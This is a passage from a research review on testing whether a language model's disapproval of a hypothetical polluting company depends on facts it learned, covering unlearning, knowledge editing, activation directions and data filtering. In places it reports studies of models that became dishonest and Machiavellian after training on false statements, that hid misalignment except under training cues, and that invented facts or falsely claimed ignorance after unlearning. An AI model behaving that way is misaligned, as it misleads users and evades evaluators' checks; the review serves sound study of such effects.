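Political content in the training data could have caused the lean, so Fulay and colleagues removed it before training. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also considered whether style could explain the lean. If words like "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing them. A much simpler model that learned only from short sequences of words showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, which contained everyday facts written by other language models.

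The facts might also have been ordinary supporting facts that gave the models good reasons for left-leaning positions. That could apply to climate policy, but the left lean was strongest on labour unions, which science questions hardly cover. On taxes and the death penalty, the models gave higher scores to the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues did not determine what caused the lean, and noted that their models might have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth.

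Later work suggests that reward models' value biases come partly from the language models they are trained from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical human preferences. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The gap narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 preferences. They also found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models.

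The Pythia models may likewise have linked true statements with left-leaning ones before Fulay and colleagues trained them. That is a guess, since Christian and colleagues tested neither political lean nor training on facts. It is also unclear how strongly language models in general lean left. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites later studies that confirm a left lean but find that earlier tests exaggerated it and that small changes in a question's format can shift it.

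Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked at the training texts themselves. They sampled documents from six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had language models classify them. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 6.3 to 1, although the two together made up only about 2 to 6% of each sample. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment, they calculated

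stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

They measured the models' stances on the same issues with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each across different wordings and repeats. The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

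Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say that it doesn't show causation. The stances in the four datasets used for the models' initial training also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another model's training data almost as well as its own. This makes it hard to attribute a model's stances to any particular dataset. The study measured opinions in the texts but didn't test whether texts that report a given fact tend to share an opinion. If the training data were open, someone testing a model's stance on Halden could check this by comparing how often texts condemn Halden when they mention the spill and when they don't.

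Reports of someone else's opinion can also affect a model's own answers. In one version of their experiment, Wu and colleagues presented the first-person reactions as the thoughts of a man called Sam. Three models' choices about themselves still shifted 15 to 17 percentage points towards the belief behind the reactions, compared with 19 to 22 when the reactions were the models' own replies. If this carries over to opinions about companies, a model that reads enough of the mayor's complaints about Halden could itself come to disapprove of Halden.

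The choice of forget set matters because training texts mix facts with stances. If researchers use newspaper reports about the spill, unlearning suppresses the outrage in those reports along with the events, so the stance may weaken even if it never depended on the events. Short, neutral questions and answers about the spill avoid most of this problem. As a check, researchers could also have another copy of the model unlearn posts that call Halden a disgrace without giving a reason. If that weakens the model's disapproval as much as unlearning the newspaper reports does, the reports' hostile tone could explain their effect. Leaving the reports out of the training data from the start would also remove both the events and the outrage.

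### A shared direction for "good" and "true"

A direction is a way of weighting the numbers in a model's activations to get a single score, which researchers can raise or lower by activation steering. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found such a direction for positive and negative sentiment in small models. Five methods produced similar directions. When the researchers swapped only the scores on the best direction between paired positive and negative phrases from film reviews, the model's verdict reversed 53.5% of the time.

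Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that one direction serves for judging both what is good and what is true. If so, an intervention on facts might change evaluations simply because both use the same direction. They found it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as follows:

1. They gave the model 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A for support or B for oppose, and separately rated its support from 0 to 9.
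2. They recorded the activations at the last position before the answer. For 134 of the statements, which the model supported and opposed about equally often, they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most.
3. They compared the directions from the two answer formats at each layer. The match was closest at layer 28, with a correlation of 0.761. There the direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation in activations, and a statement's score on it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's choice.
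4. They steered the model by adding a multiple a of the direction V to its activations h:

new h = h + aV

Pushing the model towards "support" also made it judge news headlines as more positive. To test for truth, the researchers gave the model 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "a comes before b", and asked whether each was right or wrong. They extracted a second direction from the model's activations on this task. Scores on the two directions had a correlation of 0.995.

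That figure compares how the directions score the same simple statements, so it doesn't show that the directions themselves are nearly identical. If those statements form two tight clusters, one for "right" and one for "wrong", many different directions that separate the clusters will produce almost the same scores. The directions themselves had a correlation of 0.640, or an angle of about 50 degrees. Across the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, this correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. The two kinds of judgement overlap, but an intervention on one needn't affect the other equally.

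Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. When the researchers steered it towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Asked whether a toad is a kind of frog, it stressed the differences between them when steered towards "no" and their biological classification when steered towards "yes".

### Agreement or approval?

The overlap may come from the form of the tasks. "Do you support this statement?" and "Is this statement right or wrong?" both require the model to accept or reject a sentence, and the researchers recorded the activations just before the model answered. The direction might therefore represent agreement rather than a common measure of goodness and truth.

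Results from the weaker models fit this explanation. In the smallest model, scores on the direction almost perfectly predicted the model's own answers about alphabetical order (0.999 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5), but were much worse at predicting the correct answers (0.719). In the largest model, they predicted the correct answers slightly better. Lu and colleagues themselves describe the factual side of the direction as assent and expect it to have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which contains no claim to accept or reject.

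One of their experiments suggests that agreement isn't the whole explanation. The model was given no statement to judge and had to choose between two words. Steering changed its choice when one word was positive and the other negative, but not when both were neutral, such as "apple" and "banana". However, the positive and negative pairs included "correct" and "incorrect", which people also use to agree and disagree.

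Two later papers show how easily this kind of ambiguity arises. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that explicitly asking a model to assess correctness significantly changes the extracted truth direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a classifier meant to detect truth can instead learn the answer the model is supposed to give, and that researchers can distinguish the two only in cases where they differ. For value judgements, statements that condemn something provide such cases. A model that agrees with "Halden should be banned" accepts the statement but disapproves of the company, so a high score on the direction would indicate that it tracks agreement, and a low score that it tracks approval.

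Evidence of mixing also comes from a task that doesn't involve agreement. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had models estimate the monetary value of objects in sentences about good and bad deeds. One sentence mentioned a watch on a nurse's wrist as the speaker donated a kidney. The deed has no bearing on the price of the watch, but the price ratings of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with actual prices. For GPT-5.4 nano, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.60. Both ratings used a scale from −10 to 10, which might have contributed to the overlap. But intervening on the direction for morality in the models' activations repaired the confusion, which suggests that moral judgement was distorting the estimates.

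Even moral judgements lie along more than one direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate classifiers for six moral themes, such as care and fairness. The classifiers' directions had an average similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found distinct directions for different moral themes. Disapproval of Halden for hiding the spill could therefore be partly separate from disapproval for the harm it caused, and removing one fact might weaken only one of them.

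For the Halden test, a shared direction for agreement is a problem mainly when the same yes-or-no format measures both knowledge and stance. Suppose unlearning trains the model to answer "no" when asked whether Halden polluted the river. Before unlearning, the model says "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether the town should reject a Halden plant, and 20% when asked whether the town should welcome one. Afterwards, "yes" to rejecting the plant falls to 55%. If the model's stance has softened, "yes" to welcoming the plant should rise to around 45%. If that also falls, to 10%, the model has mostly become more likely to say "no" to questions about Halden. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing knowledge with written answers and stance with a choice between bids.

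### When an attitude hides knowledge

An attitude can also affect which facts a model states. For example, models trained on reactions expressing incapacity answered "I don't know" more often. To check that these models still had the knowledge, Wu and colleagues compared them with models trained on the opposite belief. They asked both groups multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with and without "I don't know" as an option. Without that option, the groups' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. When the option was added to the questions both groups had answered correctly, the models trained to express incapacity gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the other models did.

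Copying a phrase from the training data probably does not explain the effect. "I don't know" appeared about equally often in the reactions about being incapable (4 of 343) and about being worthless (5 of 343), yet the models trained on worthlessness showed a smaller effect. Models trained on incapacity were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop when told that an answer was wrong. In most of the models tested, a prompt describing the belief produced the same effects without further training, but in Qwen3-8B only training produced them.

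The figures compare two trained attitudes, so part of the gap may come from unusual confidence in the models trained to express capability. The researchers also calculated the probabilities of preset answers instead of having the models write their own. Hidden knowledge may not explain every difference, since Qwen3-8B was 1.5 to 5.5 points less accurate on a separate set of factual questions after training on negative beliefs than after training on positive ones.

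Suppose researchers train a copy of the model to drop its disapproval of Halden, and the copy's recall of the spill falls from 90% to 60% when "I don't know" is an option but stays at 88% when it isn't. The copy has kept the facts but chooses "I don't know" more often. A researcher who tested only with that option would wrongly conclude that removing the stance had removed a third of the knowledge, and that the two were inseparable.

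## Can the intervention itself change the stance?

Suppose researchers train a model to attribute the spill to Ostrey, and it then picks Halden in almost half of the equal bids. The new fact may have removed the model's reason to disapprove of Halden. But the training may also have weakened its stance against pollution in general, and training on some other fact might have done the same. The basic matched control, which applies the same intervention to irrelevant facts, can detect this side effect only if both interventions produce it. Recent experiments suggest that side effects depend on which facts researchers change and how fully the model accepts the change.

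### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

Training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, where a model trained only to write insecure code began to suggest violence to make quick money. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that training on false statements with no harmful content can have a similar effect.

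The researchers had a model write wrong answers to maths problems and to questions about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and a very wrong one was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level in each subject.

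Among the copies trained on maths errors, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, copies became more misaligned when the training answers were less plausible to the original model.

The copies had learned to write the wrong answers, but they still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from this inconsistency.

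They also ran a version with single facts, which is closer to the Halden test. From 20 candidate facts, they kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true, such as that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. For each fact they wrote 120 questions, including some that only touched on it, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone from London. A model then answered these questions under one of three instructions:

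- **True:** answer according to what really happened.
- **Instructed-false:** answer incorrectly, on the basis of a stated false claim, and never admit that the claim is false.
- **Immersive-false:** answer as a model that knows the false claim to be true, given a description of a world where it is true and of what followed from it.

The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the copies learned only from the questions and answers. Copies trained on the true answers gave about as many misaligned answers as the original model.

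To measure how much of the old belief remained, the researchers used a probe that scores how true a statement appears from the model's activations. They calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts)

Suppose the statements blaming Halden average 0.9 before training, those blaming Ostrey average 0.3, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The model's belief in the truth is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.5. If the averages after training are 0.5 and 0.7, the surviving belief is −0.5, and the false claim has replaced the true one. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, the surviving belief is 1.0, even if the model now answers "Ostrey" every time.

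All the copies trained on instructed-false answers stated the false fact, but they differed in how much of the old belief survived. The more of it survived, the more misaligned the copy was, with correlations of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. (The 0.96 apparently leaves out a false fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the surviving belief would predict.)

The immersive-false answers caused less misalignment than the instructed-false ones for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second, with one tie. They also left most copies with a surviving belief below zero.

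This comparison supports the idea that leftover belief causes misalignment, but the two kinds of training differed in more than belief. Even at the same level of surviving belief, the copies trained on immersive-false answers were less misaligned. The instructed-false answers came from a model told to be wrong, and their wording may have carried traces of that instruction. A simple word-counting classifier distinguished the two kinds of answer 89% of the time, but only 60% on a fact it hadn't seen.

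### What this means for choosing an edit

A shallow edit can make the model's disapproval of Halden look independent of the facts. The results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the same edit could also cause the opposite error. In the copies trained on wrong answers, dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism increased most. A more ruthless model might disregard who polluted the river. It could then pick Halden in half of the bids while still representing Halden as guilty, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that its disapproval had depended on the spill. The direction of this effect is a guess, since nobody has measured how such a model evaluates companies. The model might instead become hostile to all of them.

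Researchers should therefore use a coherent story about Ostrey rather than answers written under an order to blame Ostrey, even though the story changes more than the spill. They should also check the surviving belief before they measure the stance. They can't rely on reading the training data to spot the risk. A safety filter flagged at most about 2% of any false-fact dataset, and its results didn't predict which of the two versions would cause more misalignment.

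Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen and Gemma models on questions and answers. They did not test training on synthetic documents, which resembles their immersive version and might be safer for the same reason. They also did not test training a model to withhold what it knows. Unlearning that teaches a model to answer "I don't know" about a river it can still identify seems to create a similar inconsistency, but it is not known whether this causes misalignment.

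### Edits that affect other subjects

An edit can also affect what a model writes about unrelated subjects. Pope and colleagues used ROME to make their ten edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where a man called Abel Seyler died. The edits worked by the usual measures, with 98% accuracy on the edited statements.

To look for side effects, the researchers had one model read answers from before and after the edits and describe a difference between them. Another model then used that description to guess whether the original or the edited model had written new answers, and the researchers kept the descriptions that helped it do better than chance. On prompts that were the start of a Wikipedia sentence, about 37 of 50 descriptions passed.

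The edited model often wrote about politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union regardless of the prompt, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also tended to answer as if it were filling in an assessment form. None of these changes showed up in the yes-or-no tests. The new topics match the edits, which suggests that the content of the edits caused the shift, but the experiment covered only one set of ten edits and had no comparison model with different edits.

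Suppose an edit about Halden mentions waste and a regulator. When asked whether a school should accept Halden's sponsorship, the model might then bring up waste and regulators, and a judge could score that as disapproval. The stance would seem to survive even if the model no longer disfavored Halden in its choices. An edit about a licensed treatment plant could instead fill the answers with permits and compliance, so that the stance would seem to disappear even if the model still disfavored Halden.

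Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, edited biographical facts such as a person's gender, citizenship or field of work, and found side effects on social bias. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that the model GPT-J wrote before and after edits. They found significantly more sexism after edits to gender, and more xenophobia and racism after edits to citizenship. After one edit changed a physicist from male to female, GPT-J's description began by calling him "a female cat". With the same editing method, edits to gender also reduced GPT-J's accuracy on people's fields of work from 24% to 7%, although nobody had edited those facts.

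Most of the gender edits changed men into women, and most of the citizenship edits replaced a European country with an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one. The edits may therefore have exposed prejudices the model already had about those groups rather than creating new ones. A replacement fact about Halden can likewise bring in attitudes the model already has. If the new fact is that the waste went to a plant abroad, the model's view of Halden may shift with its view of that country.

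Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, found that even one edit can have broad effects. They edited Llama 3 with a single biased sentence, such as one saying that the poor performer in a maths class is female. They then asked questions that didn't include enough information to answer, such as whether the secretary was the man or the woman who arrived late. The model gave more biased answers about gender and, in most cases, about other matters such as race and religion. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the added bias.

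The bias scores may have risen simply because the model learned to say "unknown" less often, rather than because it became more prejudiced. The edit replaced the answer "unknown" with "female", and the researchers counted any answer that named a group as biased. They compared the scores with the unedited model's, but not with those of a model that had learned to name someone in a harmless case. Similarly, an edit that teaches a model to name Ostrey might make it less likely to answer "it depends" when asked about Halden. That would change its stance score without changing which side it leans towards.

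Even the facts in the control may not be neutral. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that one copy of a model trained to prefer coastal teams and another trained to prefer southern ones both changed their political ratings in ways the training data did not clearly explain. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports similar shifts after training on narrow, apparently harmless datasets of the kind people use to adapt a model to a subject. A false address that puts Halden's head office in a famously conservative town might change the model's views on regulation, even though the address seems irrelevant to the spill.

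### Refusals, repetition and invented facts

Unlearning has side effects that are easier to see. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would admit that they no longer knew something. They applied nine unlearning methods to two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked about hazardous biology. One question was about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because it caused heart problems. After RMU, which scrambles a model's activations, the model invented a description of the drug. After negative preference optimisation, it repeated meaningless symbols.

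The model unlearned with RMU declined to answer only 1.4% of the questions about the forgotten material. Further training to say "I don't know" raised this to 63%, but the model declined again on only 26% of all the questions when they were repeated. Another method trained the model to decline but didn't scramble its internal representations first. That model often said it didn't know, yet still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

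Each of these behaviours can distort a stance score in either direction. A model that avoids the subject of Halden can look neutral when asked for an opinion and hostile when choosing between bids. Asking a second time helps distinguish a model that habitually declines to answer from one that has no preference, though a model might also pick a firm at random just because it was asked again.

A model can also choose "I don't know" because it prefers that option's position in the list. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models unlearned by gradient ascent and related methods chose it often. These models chose the fifth option about as often when it said "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, a model unlearned by negative preference optimisation chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant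 sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

A model with this problem might always pick the second of two bids. If Halden's bid always comes first, the model will seem to oppose Halden completely. If the order alternates, it will score zero, as if it had no stance. Researchers should still alternate the order, but they should also report how often the model picks the same bid after the two swap places. That rate will be high for a model with a real preference and zero for one that chooses only by position.

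Invented facts are harder to handle, because they can give the model new reasons. A model that no longer knows about the spill might claim that Halden sold faulty valves to a hospital and argue against the plant for that reason. Its score would still show disapproval, but the disapproval might now depend on the valves. Or the model might invent a prize for river conservation and argue for the plant. Researchers could collect the claims in its answers and check whether the same ones recur across fresh conversations. They could also ask about a company that doesn't exist. If the model invents scandals for that company too, unlearning has probably made it prone to inventing scandals about companies in general.

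How much this happens depends on the method and the questions. The model that unlearned Harry Potter left blanks when completing sentences about particular people and things, but Pope and colleagues found no reliable difference on 135 sets of personality questions. A question about Halden is more like the sentence completions, so finding no difference on a personality test would give little reassurance about the model's answers on Halden.

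### Matching the controls to the side effects

Researchers can measure the effect of training alone by training a copy of the model on true facts it already knows. This copy should see as many questions and answers as the copy that learns about Ostrey, in the same style. If its stance on Halden shifts, the facts can't be the reason, as long as the training doesn't mention Halden's conduct.

That copy never learns to state anything false, so it can't show the effect that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. A further copy should learn false facts that have nothing to do with Halden's conduct. The researchers should match these to the Ostrey claim in several ways:

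- **Number of edits:** *KLOD* (2026) cites studies in which models forgot earlier edits or did worse on other tasks as edits accumulated.
- **Length of answers:** in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but differences in the length of the answers largely explained the effect.
- **Belief:** the original model should hold the true versions as firmly as it holds Halden's guilt, and about as much of that belief should survive the training.

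Suppose the researchers also measure the model's stance on Velm, an invented toy maker that once sold unsafe cots. On the scale from −1 to 1, the scores might be:

| Copy of the model | Stance on Halden | Stance on Velm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| Trained on true facts it already knew | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| Trained on unrelated false facts | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Trained on the claim that Ostrey caused the spill | −0.30 | −0.28 |

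The Ostrey claim moved the Halden score by 0.30. Training of any kind accounts for 0.02 of this and learning to state falsehoods for another 0.22, which leaves 0.06 for the spill if the effects add up. The Velm scores are consistent with this, because the copy trained on the Ostrey claim also became milder about unsafe cots. With only the true-fact control, the researchers would have attributed 0.28 to the spill.

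A difference of 0.06 is hard to measure. With 2,000 independent choices per copy, it would be only about twice its standard error, and that calculation ignores differences between training runs. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset, and note that their error estimates don't cover this variation. A Halden test should train every copy several times from different random starting points.

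One unrelated company isn't enough, because a single score can hide what changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. They also calculated an overall rate of misalignment for each model from its answers to a standard set of eight questions. Among pairs of trained models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. So two copies could look equally damaged overall even if only one had become more tolerant of pollution. The unrelated stances should include some about pollution, some about companies and some about neither.

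Some of the control questions should also resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that gave no misaligned answers on standard tests but gave some when the prompt contained cues from their training data. Questions about Halden will contain such cues, including the company's name, while questions about Velm may not. The model could then seem undamaged everywhere except on Halden, which is what the researchers would expect if the fact had mattered. To check for this, they could add training data in the same style that changes only another company's address, and see whether the model's stance on that company changes too.

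Finally, researchers should decide how to handle unusable answers before they see any results. Domingues and colleagues leave out answers that a judge rates as incoherent, and flag any model that becomes more misaligned while losing more than five percentage points of general ability. They count a refusal as good behaviour when the request was harmful, but leave it out when the question had a right answer. Leaving out incoherent answers can bias the result, because the remaining answers may not be typical. In their study, one model's share of coherent answers fell by as much as 27 percentage points on average.

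The rule for scoring refusals can decide the result. Suppose a model scored −0.60 before unlearning. After unlearning, it is given 100 pairs of equal bids and picks the other firm 45 times, picks Halden 15 times, and declines to choose 40 times. If the researchers leave out the refusals, it scores −0.50, a slightly weaker stance. If they count refusals as neutral, it scores −0.30, half of what it was. If they count every refusal as a contract Halden didn't get, it scores −0.70, a stronger disapproval than before.

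## Does control over the training data give a clearer answer?

Every intervention described so far alters a finished model, so it can leave traces of the facts behind or damage something else. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a reference model without any text about Halden's spill, cover-up and fine. That model has no hidden traces of the facts and no learned tendency to withhold them. If its stance against Halden is as strong as the original model's, the original would probably have had that stance without those facts too.

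Unlearning tries to imitate this result. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) defines the ideal as a model whose outputs match those of one retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, and *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) calls such retraining "exact" unlearning. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a common score based on a statistical test that compares the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference, but this may be because there were too few questions to detect one.

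However, the reference model shows whether the disapproval would have formed without the facts, while unlearning shows whether it lasts once they are gone. Suppose the original model scores −0.60, the reference model −0.10, and a copy that has unlearned the facts −0.45. The facts caused most of the disapproval, since a model trained without them has little. But if the copy passes the checks for leftover knowledge, its remaining disapproval no longer depends on them. The on-line account predicts the same for a newspaper reader who has forgotten why she dislikes Halden. This lasting effect of the deleted documents is a failure by the standard of exact unlearning, but it is the finding in the Halden test.

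### What a reference model costs

Training the models takes far more computation than removing the documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models from scratch on a full dataset and on versions without material related to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents passed a check against a list of suspicious terms, and running a classifier on the rest took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training. But each version of the data needed its own training run.

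One run per version isn't enough either. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated a stretch of training on the same data in the same order and got different results, which they attribute to noise from splitting the work across processors. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, define the influence of some training data by how easily models trained with it can be told apart from models trained without it. They estimate this from a single run because measuring it directly would take hundreds of runs.

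Researchers also need access to the original training text, which few developers publish. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), a researcher who worked with the open Olmo models says that studies like his are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without that access.

### Removing documents before the model learns from them

Repeating only part of the training takes less compute. Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers publish the training text and intermediate versions of the models. They chose facts that a model had just learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, then repeated the training from an earlier version with some documents replaced.

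The researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which changed 0.5 to 4.7% of the text. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17 to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

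The models had already been trained on other documents before the repeated stretch, so they may have partly learned some of these facts. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a whole corpus instead. They started with a small model trained on English and trained copies of it on different versions of a large Persian corpus. They tested each copy in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with four plausible wrong answers for each.

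| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that mention neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| No Persian text at all | – | 26.0% |

Training on the full Persian text added 20.6 points to the accuracy of a model that had read no Persian. Deleting the sentences that mentioned both names removed only about a third of that gain, while deleting every mention of the subject removed about two thirds. The random deletions show that the loss of text alone did not cause these drops. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model combined facts from different sentences. For example, a report might name Halden in one sentence and say in the next that "the company" had let waste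 into the river.

Some of the model's remaining accuracy in Persian came from English. After the strictest deletion, its Persian accuracy was 39.9% on questions it answered correctly in English and 24.4% on the others. A reference model for Halden would therefore have to be trained without the German reports of the spill as well as the English ones.

Finding all the relevant documents is harder when a fact doesn't consist of two names. For exam questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used search software to find related documents. In all six comparisons, accuracy fell more when they replaced documents that matched a question's words than when they replaced documents that matched its meaning. In the most successful case, accuracy on science questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, still far above the 25% baseline.

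### Why removing every mention defeats the test

Deleting every document that mentions Halden would be the safest way to remove the facts, but it would also remove the opinions, as unlearning everything about the company does. The reference model would then be neutral only because its training data never mentioned Halden. Ceron and colleagues found that stances in training text correlate closely with models' own stances, so losing the opinions could matter as much as losing the facts.

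Removing a whole subject is still useful for other questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured how writing about AI affects a model's alignment by deleting documents about AI, about 9% of the initial training text. The researchers deliberately removed too much so that few of these documents would remain. This design can measure the combined effect of everything people write about AI, but can't separate the effect of reported events from the effect of opinions about them.

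A stance test would have to separate factual reports from judgements sentence by sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn from short passages within documents, so filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. For Halden, a classifier could mark sentences that report the spill and sentences that judge the company. Researchers would then train one model without the reports and another without the judgements.

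Sentences that do both, such as "Halden covered up the spill", would need rewriting. An experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues suggests that small rewrites can be enough. They measured gender bias as the difference in a model's accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype about a profession and sentences that went against it. When they swapped only the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions, the bias fell in both models. However, a link between a profession and a pronoun is much simpler than disapproval of a company.

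Even a perfect classifier would leave hints of the facts in the training data. For example, "Nobody who fished that river will forgive Halden" is a judgement, but it also suggests what happened. Researchers would therefore need to ask the model trained without the reports the same indirect questions they would ask an unlearned model.

Researchers might also replace the deleted reports with neutral sentences, so that the model still recognises the company. Oji and colleagues tried this with the subjects of their facts, using template sentences, and accuracy fell further, from 32.4% to 28.0%. They suggest that the repetitive text may have weakened what the model knew from English. Real articles about Halden's products would be a better way to keep the name familiar.

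### Inventing the company

Halden has stood in for a real company so far, but researchers could also run the test with Halden as a fictional company. No model would have been trained on text about it, so the researchers would control everything a model learned about it. They could take one trained model and train four copies of it further on descriptions of Halden's products and location. The first copy would get nothing more. The second would also get neutral reports of the spill, the cover-up and the fine, the third would get posts that condemn Halden without giving a reason, and the fourth would get both. The researchers would then use unlearning to remove the three facts from all four copies. The first and third copies never learned those facts, so they would show what damage the unlearning itself does.

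The stance scores might be:

| What the copy read | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reports nor posts | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reports only | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Posts only | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| Reports and posts | −0.60 | −0.42 |

With −0.05 as the neutral point, the copy that read both kept 67% of its disapproval. Most of that probably came from the posts, because its final score is close to that of the copy that read only the posts. Testing only the copy that read both might therefore lead a researcher to overestimate how much disapproval outlasts the facts behind it. The copy that read only the reports is more informative because it was given no opinions about Halden and had to evaluate the facts itself. It kept only 17% of its disapproval after losing those facts. A final score near −0.35 would have shown that the model kept its own judgement without the facts that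 supported it.

A reference model is easy to train in this design. *DUSK* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on all its documents and another, with the same settings, on the retain set alone. Researchers can also repeat the test with many companies. *From Style to Facts* (2025) trained nearly 700 models on facts about real and invented subjects, matching each invented subject with a real one and giving each the same number of facts. The facts were also written in mutually exclusive pairs. Researchers could use such a pair to train half of the models on the statement that Halden spilled the waste and the other half on the statement that Ostrey did, so that neither name could explain the result.

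The reports should have the same format in every copy. According to *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), how well a model could unlearn facts depended on whether they had appeared one at a time or together in longer passages, even when the model had learned them about equally well either way.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that models given false facts become more likely to accept other invented things as real. All four copies are trained on text about a company that doesn't exist, so this side effect should be about the same in each.

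### Implanting the stance

Training a model to disapprove of something takes little data. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions about a public figure, each with a negative answer, and 100 on unrelated topics, each with a balanced answer. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these 200 pairs. Another model then rated the tone of the four models' answers to new questions from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

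Mistral's answers averaged about 2.0 on the public figure and 3.8 on other topics. The gap was smallest in a DeepSeek model, which averaged 2.4 and 3.4. These figures compare answers on different subjects rather than the same model before and after training, so some of the gap may predate the experiment. When Min and colleagues audited the original models, they flagged Llama 3.1 for consistently describing the same person negatively. Min and colleagues measured tone, so the models might still have chosen to hire the person they criticised.

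Panda and colleagues added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to a standard set of training conversations, then compared the trained model with one that had not seen the slanted examples. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The test had only ten questions on each subject, so a few answers could account for much of the difference. The questions required a choice between a critical and a favourable statement, which is closer to a stance than tone is.

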